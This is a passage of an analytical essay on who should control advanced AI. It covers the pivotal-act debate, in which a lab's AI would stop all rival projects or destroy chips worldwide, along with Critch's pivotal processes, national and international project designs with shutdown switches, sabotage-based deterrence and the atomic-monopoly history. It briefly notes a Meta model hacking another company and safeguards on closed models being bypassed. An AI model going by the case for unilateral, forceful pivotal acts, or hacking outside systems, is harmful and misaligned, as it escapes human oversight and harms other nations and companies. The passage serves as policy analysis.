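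The paper nevertheless concludes that this scenario makes a coalition of democracies more desirable. A company's AGI might answer to the chief executive, who could outwit the board, whereas governments in a coalition could oppose any member that became authoritarian. The paper argues for excluding non-democracies, partly on the grounds that the United States probably would not give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

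Forethought suggests several further rules:

- The arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. The countries that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat did this.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes. Otherwise a country might gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and believable assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the model or attack.

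Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and does not claim that such a project would be best overall. Its reasoning also shows that bringing in more governments makes it less likely that one person will rule the world, but more likely that the project will be able to. An agreement to renegotiate protects the rest of the world only if the coalition honors it even when nobody can force the coalition to.

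### The case for a pivotal act

In Forethought's scenario, the project acquires its power by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the first group with a powerful and controllable AI may have to use it deliberately, in what he calls a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It must either settle matters in humanity's favour or greatly raise the chance of a good outcome. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% would be very good but not pivotal. He keeps the definition narrow because researchers could otherwise stretch it to cover whatever they already work on. Someone could argue, for instance, that a paper on driverless lorries and unemployment might ease tensions between countries and so make an AI arms race less likely.

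A pivotal act need not involve force. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI makes digital copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years to work on AI safety for every day that passed outside. But the act that people usually argue about is stopping all other AGI projects. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could kill everyone if its developers fail to align it.
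2. When one group can build AGI, others will soon be able to as well.
3. One safe system does not make the others safe. If ten later projects each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 40%.
4. Governments and persuasion will not stop all of them in time.
5. Therefore the first group that can control a powerful AI should use it to stop the others.

Yudkowsky adds that no mild version would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes him as saying, "There are no pivotal weak acts." His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the specialised chips that AI runs on, worldwide. He says he chose it to be frank about how frightening any such act would be.

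The third step is the most important and the hardest to dispute, because one developer's caution does not make other developers careful. But it assumes that a single dangerous AI could defeat the defences that safe AIs had helped build. If defence turned out to be easier than attack, the world could survive some failures, so nobody would need to prevent every one.

The fourth step brings back the tension between premise 1 and step 6. The case works only if effective restraint is impossible until one group has a very powerful AI.

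### Should a small group decide for everyone?

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered this objection in 2022. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be the best way to manage the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he argued, the job falls to whoever happens to be able to prevent a catastrophe. He also doubted that a committee would do the job well.

But Soares did not think the group should then design the future. He called it morally imperative that no small part of humanity do that directly, including any company, government or nation. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their moral views permanent. People today may be just as wrong about something, so he thought the group should end the immediate danger, make no other lasting decisions, and leave the larger questions to a process that lets people's values keep improving.

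Soares was fairly confident that this could work, because once nobody could destroy the world with AGI, people could take as long as they needed to choose a good process. He also thought the researchers working seriously on alignment already took equality and moral humility for granted, and that a group capable of aligning AGI would probably be wise enough to give up power.

This answer has some merit, because preventing a disaster is different from choosing how everyone lives. A group could stop a nuclear war without having to decide how people lived afterwards. But to stop AGI, somebody would have to watch chip factories and data centres for as long as the danger lasted, decide what counted as a violation, and judge when it was safe to stop watching. The group would also have to choose which process to hand the future to, and different processes would lead to different futures.

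Soares's evidence about character is weaker. It concerns researchers who shared his views in 2022 and held no such power. Company executives or officials could run the first successful project. Technical skill is also not obviously a sign that someone would willingly give up control.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that AGI was dangerous and that the world could not let unsafe projects run forever. But he thought no AI laboratory should plan to stop the others by force, because the plan would do harm long before the laboratory could carry it out.

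The harm would begin with hiring, because the laboratory would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, and such people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the laboratory grew, its employees would know one another less well, and anyone who voiced a more conventional opinion might look like a potential traitor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear the staff, since people willing to attack other companies for the greater good might do the same to their own.

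If the laboratory did get a powerful AI, its staff would be under great pressure to act before a competitor could defend itself or shut them down. It would be bad to make an irreversible decision under that pressure.

Rivals would learn of the plan, if only from employees who changed jobs. They would fear both losing the race and what the winner might do to them, deliberately or by mistake. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity of this kind makes a disaster more likely.

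One reader of Critch's essay replied that a laboratory's early intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a pivotal act if the act were a bad idea. That might be true once the AGI exists, but rivals have to decide before then how fast to develop their own, and they have no reason to trust advice from somebody else's AI.

Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act contained a simple mistake, which was to conclude from "somebody must stop unsafe projects" that "we must stop them", as though no one outside the laboratory could help. He expected companies to develop alarming capabilities before they reached AGI. They could then show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and the outsiders could help regulate AI. He even wanted humanity to have a way to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI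 developers to build it.

Events in 2026 partly support this. The American government ordered Fable 5 off the market, which shows that outsiders can act quickly when the evidence alarms them, but it rejected a general slowdown. Restricting one product falls far short of stopping every unsafe project in the world.

### Many actors instead of one

Critch proposed that many institutions should produce the protective result together, in what he called a pivotal process. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and each state installed them on its own territory. The gradual change would let people correct mistakes, and no one would have reason to fear a sudden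 attack by a single group. Critch did not predict that such a process would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and use force against countries that refused to take part, and he asked who would control that force. The question is fair, because any lasting ban on dangerous AI needs a way to deal with people who ignore it, whether one laboratory or a hundred governments enforce it. Under Critch's proposal, though, those who use the force would at least answer to somebody.

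Another reader, who had worked on secure computer systems, was more worried about mistakes in detection. The network could miss a rogue AI and fail at its only task, or it could raise a false alarm and possibly destroy equipment in a foreign country that had never agreed to the scheme. A single group carrying out a pivotal act would face the same problem, with fewer people to check its judgement.

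Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but thought they were very unlikely to be enough. He put the chance that such a process will be the reason humanity survives, if it does, at about 2–5%. He argued that complicated plans with many participants are harder to check for flaws, and that careful projects are already slower than careless ones. Each extra approval could make a careful project safer but the world less safe, because somebody else would build advanced AI first. He compared this to American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They prevented any harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

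Bensinger also objected to treating the subject as villainous. He wrote that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, people should be able to discuss it openly in advance, so that nobody has to improvise one in a hurry. A critic in the same discussion thought planned pivotal acts had only a 2–5% chance of being the solution, the same range Bensinger gave to processes.

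The objection that cooperation is too slow has become more serious since 2022. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments may have only about a year before AI can take over AI research. But that would also leave little time to prepare a pivotal act, which requires a very powerful AI that reliably does what its owners intend. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. A group that tried to stop the others with an AI it wrongly believed it controlled could cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

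These forecasters expect an intelligence explosion very soon, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and do not want the winner to use the explosion against everyone else. In their group's longer proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China negotiate a deal and stop training frontier models until alignment research has made enough progress, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Unlike a pivotal act, a pause does not require anyone to have solved alignment first.

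Today's small leads also make a pivotal act harder to plan. A laboratory three months ahead would have about three months to make its AI safe, test it, decide what to do and do it, or less if a rival stole the model. Two evenly matched laboratories might become capable of a pivotal act at the same time, and if each planned to shut the other down, each would have a reason to move first.

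## Should there be a single project run by states?

If two laboratories might each try to shut the other down, a government could prevent this by merging them. In a centralised project, a country or coalition merges its separate AGI efforts into one. Other proposals would give states control of advanced AI, or a veto over it, without merging projects. The table compares the proposals on who decides, who is left out, what restrains the people in control, and how their control ends. The last row covers the main alternative, which is to spread AI so widely that nobody controls it.

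| Proposal | Who decides | Who is left out | What restrains them | How control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead held by democracies | A coalition of governments, working with AI companies | Autocracies, until they accept the coalition's terms | Elections and courts at home | No date |
| National project | The US government | Other countries | The US constitution, courts and civil service | When officials judge that the danger has passed |
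| International project | Member states, with 52% of votes for the US | Countries that break the project's rules | Two-thirds votes and shared off-switches | New treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Open global investment | Company boards, under the host country's law | People and states with nothing to invest | Shareholders, regulators and courts | No date |
| Mutual deterrence | Each major power for itself | States too weak to threaten sabotage | Fear of sabotage | When the threats stop being believable |
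| Wide distribution | Users, and the companies that supply them | Rival states, if chip controls continue | Competition | Nobody has control to give up |

### A lead held by democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chip-making machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest.

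Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, with a reactor and heavy water it had received for peaceful purposes. A coalition that shares powerful AI might similarly give recipients the means to compete with it.

The coalition's lead might be temporary, but Amodei hopes that democracies could make it durable and create an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The plan has no date for the coalition to give up its superiority, and Amodei admits that making it work would take "extraordinarily wise decisions". In January 2026 he added that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder summarises it. Each government would presumably judge for itself whether it was keeping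 to this limit.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that such a race would have no winner, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as both already have for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but they would have to hold back AGI until they could quantify its risks, as jet engine makers do. The two countries would then press all other countries to adopt similar rules.

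That last step would give two governments great power over the rest of the world, so Tegmark also needs to explain who would restrain them. But they would be enforcing a limit they had also accepted, which is easier to defend than enforcing a lead. One reader of his essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Amodei and Tegmark fear both outcomes but weigh them differently.

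### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project in "The Project", chapter IV of his 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts like Boeing's, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Later that year, the U.S.-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its recommendation covered funding, contracts and priority access to supplies, but not who would control the finished AGI.

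Aschenbrenner's best argument is that no chief executive should have sole control of superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies do not keep nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies own them. They have long experience of keeping armies under civilian control, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thinks only a government could keep foreign spies out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year of research, treats it as almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

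Aschenbrenner's argument about command relies on checks such as generals refusing illegal orders. But this check might not restrain a government with superintelligence, because an obedient AI workforce would let it depend on far fewer people. Aschenbrenner also expects private companies to develop civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed", but the people running the project would probably decide when it had passed.

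He describes his main claim as a forecast rather than a recommendation. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that modern armies depend completely on electricity, yet private inventors and companies developed it and governments bought it. In December 2026 the American laboratories were still separate companies. The order against Fable 5 suggests that the government can exercise a lot of control without merging them.

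### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers an unusually concrete design, with a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. Non-members that respected this limit and attacked nobody would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that broke either condition would lose all trade related to AI.

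Votes would follow ownership, which the treaty divides as follows:

- The United States holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% between them.
- All countries in good standing share 10%.
- Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but the companies' shares carry no votes.

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes. Since the nine founders together hold 67%, the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders or some votes from non-founders.

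This protection would disappear if shares worth at least 22% carried no vote, because the American 52% would then be at least two-thirds of the remaining votes and the United States could take major decisions alone too. Companies could cause this by buying most of the shares open to them. As a further safeguard, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision, which would require the consent of at least five of America's partners. But this rule appears only in the summary of the plan, not in the draft treaty.

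The physical safeguards could matter more than the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. The United States' partners would have some leverage, since the Dutch could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips.

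The model for such a project is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61% of the shares. In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced the temporary first one. It capped any member's vote at 40% and tied each member's share to how much it used the satellites. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

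The United States, then the dominant state in satellite telephone calls, gave up its majority when an agreement obliged it to renegotiate. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy never achieved as much. But the United States lost little of its power by giving up that control, and it still needed other countries to take part in the calls. A state that controlled superintelligence might not need other countries at all. Renegotiating five years after AGI could also be too late if a fast intelligence explosion had already let one member overpower the rest.

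Forethought itself has become more hesitant about the idea. It now thinks an intelligence explosion may be milder than it expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may do more to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Shares and threats

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests a model closer to existing arrangements, in which private companies would continue developing AGI under their host country's law, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Foreign investors would then have less reason to fear or sabotage a project whose success would also make them richer. The model needs no new world institution, which is an advantage if AGI arrives soon. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which would bring them closer to this model.

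The weakness is that a share of the profits is different from a share of control. A small foreign shareholder could not stop the company from misusing its AI or the host government from seizing the company. Most people in the world are too poor to invest and would depend on somebody else's generosity.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that if a state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort. They might start with cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every major power from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, and it opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because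 such a project would be visible and provocative.

This kind of deterrence has the advantage of not depending on anyone's good intentions, but each side has to know how advanced the others' AI is. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't detect a better algorithm running on the same chips. Deterrence fails if a government misses a rival's breakthrough, and a government that wrongly thinks it has detected one may attack a nuclear power for no reason.

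### What would merging the laboratories change?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Merging the laboratories would end most of the racing between them, though teams within the project might still compete. But Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could also reduce racing, and that some competition is useful because companies examine one another's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

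A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up American work and lengthen the country's lead, which would give it more time for caution later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, and a large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. A project whose whole purpose was to beat China would also be politically hard to pause, even when a pause was most needed.

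A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would be a more tempting target, and would probably face more serious attacks sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think better security would do more to protect the model from smaller thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have even more reason to attack a single project. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

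Their deciding objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several projects, people at rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to one person. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, while a monopoly could keep them for itself. The law could require a single project to sell access, but officials could later reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive.

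Their best guess is therefore that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress that the question is very unclear. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still want a single project, if it would make a pause easier.

In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate racing between Western companies. The US government weakened that assumption in 2026 when it rejected a slowdown. This supports merging the projects less than it might seem to, because the same government would run the merged project. As Hadshar and Davidson point out, a good outcome depends on the US government doing a good job whether there is one project or several.

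They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell its rivals the models it had trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

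They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for one of them. A central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then pass near-frontier models to competing companies to adapt and sell. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval for each large step up in capability.

### Safeguards inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the laboratories should merge, and asks how to make a merged project less dangerous. Some of the proposed rules come from factories and nuclear power stations:

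- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
- Before training starts, before the project uses a model internally and before it gives a model new permissions, the technical team must present evidence that this is safe. A board of technical experts then has to approve by more than a simple majority.
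- Staff who disagree on safety grounds can take their case to a panel, and a representative can speak for them so that they stay anonymous.
- A separate division prepares for crises such as theft of the model, an attack by another country, or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

A single project could apply one set of rules for pausing without the risk that a laxer American competitor would overtake it. This is an advantage over companies' present safety policies, which let them lower their standards when rivals do.

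The rules would probably work better against accidents than against a deliberate seizure of power. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that Congress should give the board legal authority over the main decisions, but also notes that a President might be able to create the project under the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets the government compel companies to accept its contracts. Lawyers dispute how far that power goes. If it goes far enough, the project could begin before Congress had created any board.

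### Spreading AI as widely as possible

Mark Zuckerberg rejects the idea of a single controller. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it "seems dangerous" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*. Two weeks later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity and business. He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things.

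The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *Plural AI* (2026), comparing AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the Pope had reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

This position is attractive mainly because it does not require a trustworthy ruler. Every other proposal needs a reason to expect that the people in control would give up their power, and in most of them that reason is weak.

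The main objection is that wide access makes misuse harder to stop. The example of the lawyer works because a court hears both sides, but the victims of an engineered virus get no chance to respond. Zuckerberg proposes to control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of cures, and change course if harmful cases appear. By then it could be too late for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. He showed some of this caution himself in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) also points out that his essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

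Naam accepts that attackers have the advantage for now and expects break-ins to get worse before defenders catch up. He adds that many current attacks use closed commercial models whose safeguards have been bypassed, so restricting open models would not prevent them. He would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Tegmark do believe this, so much of their disagreement with Naam is about facts rather than freedom.

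Zuckerberg himself describes a further problem with his argument. A self-improving AI running on a small part of the world's computers could become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies devote most of their computing power to ordinary users. The balance of power would then depend on a few companies keeping a voluntary promise that each had a strong incentive to break. Platformer also criticises him for not worrying that everybody might lose control of AI, only that somebody might monopolise it.

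Meta's board will now approve the safety criteria for new models, so that Zuckerberg does not decide alone. But he controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace the directors.

### How the excluded respond

China's response to Amodei's plan of September 2026 gives some idea of how a rival would receive a more ambitious project. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and did not object to safety rules as such. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. In a separate dispute, over American accusations of distillation, the Commerce Ministry said the United States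 was pursuing an AI monopoly.

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with his slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is the strongest form of premise 2. A Chinese official who believed it would have every reason to refuse second place and no reason to trust an American promise to share the benefits later.

The US and China have still agreed on a few things. Trump and Xi's talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026), but in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military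 Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Both governments can take these useful steps without losing ground in the race. Agreeing on chips is harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump was open to letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, perhaps two or three years from now, when newer designs have overtaken them. Analysts there expect China to respond to further restrictions with restrictions of its own.

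Countries outside the contest have even less say. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that they may have to live with systems and rules that Washington and Beijing have largely shaped. But they can choose their supplier. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among the countries of the global South, with China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year. This weakens the entente strategy's central offer, because a country that can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to join an American coalition to get one.

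## What happened when one country had the atomic bomb first?

Every plan for leading in AI depends partly on a guess about how a country would behave if it alone had a decisive technology. The United States was in that position from July 1945 to August 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who built the bombs had joined the project because they feared that somebody worse would get them first.

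### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists in several countries soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other Jewish émigrés from Europe pressed the American and British governments to act before Hitler did. Germany had excellent physicists, and a Nazi monopoly of the bomb would have been a catastrophe, so their argument for being first was about as strong as such an argument can be.

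On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces what the Allies knew about the German programme. American fears peaked in mid-1942, when Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs could fall in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, which was reasonable and also helped his case for a faster American effort. The Americans therefore sped up their work at about the same time as the Germans decided not to make a bomb a priority. The Germans thought that a bomb would cost too much and that nobody else was likely to succeed.

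They found this out slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not rule it out while any definite possibility remained.
- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
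- In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

Groves was right that a mistake could have led to the destruction of an Allied city. But almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could meet the standard he had set, and until then the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

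### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, no other scientist left wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds.

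Rotblat had asked colleagues who shared his original motive why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its use once peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

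Rotblat's departure may have had other causes too. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of his biographer, Andrew Brown, that British officials pushed him out, partly because he had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat published his account only in 1985, and admitted that he had left out personal matters. He also wrote that he could not promise to behave differently if the same situation arose.

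The work went on because the project had acquired new purposes. In an interview for the National Security Archive, Rotblat described how the aim drifted from deterring a German bomb to ending the war quickly. Japan was not a serious nuclear rival, so the original argument did not apply to it. Groves also had a longer-term aim. In an April 1945 memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, he predicted that the United States would be much safer, and world peace much more likely, if the country kept its lead (Groves, 1945). He told Freed (1963) that he had seen Russia as a future enemy almost from the start. The people who had joined the project to stop Hitler had no say when Russia replaced Germany as the rival.

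### A warning from Chicago

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of seven scientists at Compton's laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science in 1940, so secrecy would gain only a few years. Controlling the uranium supply would not work either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had its own. The United States could build more bombs than anyone else, but these would not protect its cities from a surprise attack, and a rival who expected to fall behind might even be more tempted to strike first.

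They also opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, whether or not a treaty was possible. A surprise attack, they argued, would destroy the trust a treaty needed. Without a treaty, they expected an arms race, and thought the United States should delay its start by keeping the bomb secret while it built up a stockpile. They preferred to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and offer to give it up if others accepted controls.

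A Scientific Panel (1945) of four leading physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised the government. They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but they also saw an obligation to save American lives and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June, the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed its support for using the bomb. According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, that committee had assumed from the beginning that the United States would use the bomb, and never seriously considered the dissenters' views. Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force.

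Nobody knows whether a demonstration would have led to a treaty. Franck and colleagues thought it would create the best atmosphere for one, but they warned that without an effective agreement, a nuclear arms race would be underway by the morning after America first revealed the bomb.

### The offer to share control

The United States proposed to give up its monopoly. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal chaired its five-member panel of consultants, which included Oppenheimer. The panel's plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

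In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. They did not think inspectors could police national atomic programmes that had merely promised not to make weapons. Countries could do safer work themselves, but any national plant capable of making bomb material would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, everyone would know and other countries could seize the plants on theirs.

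Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages and could keep making bombs for some of that time, so it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. The consultants accepted that the plan might end the American monopoly sooner, but thought the monopoly would end anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival at most one year out of five.

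Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made one major change by adding enforcement, which the consultants had left out so as not to suggest mistrust. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. This addressed a gap, because a treaty offers little protection if any great power can safely break it. But Time's *Atomic Age* objected that a country willing to break the treaty would probably refuse the punishment as well. Imposing it on a great power would have meant war.

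Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and only then discuss how to verify compliance. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to give them up while trusting other countries not to build their own. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had its bombs.

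Neither the American nor the Soviet government changed its position. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds no sign that the Soviets meant to negotiate seriously, and records that American officials never considered concessions on the main design of their plan. At the end of December 1946, ten countries on the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union could block the proposals with its veto in the Security Council.

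A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and said Stalin had understood that Truman wouldn't either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several of its causes might each have been enough. They also note that a radical plan that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, though its support was fragile and partly cynical.

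### Britain shut out

While the UN talks were going on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The act moved control of the bomb from the army to a civilian commission and made it a crime to give other countries information about making one.

That included Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill full collaboration after the war, and most members of Congress had never heard of the promise. Britain decided to make its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in 1952. Congress restored close cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

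During the war, "we" meant an alliance of democracies, but once the bomb worked it meant only the United States. The American promise to its weaker partner lasted less than two years, which America's junior partners in a joint AI project would have reason to remember.

### Should America have threatened war?

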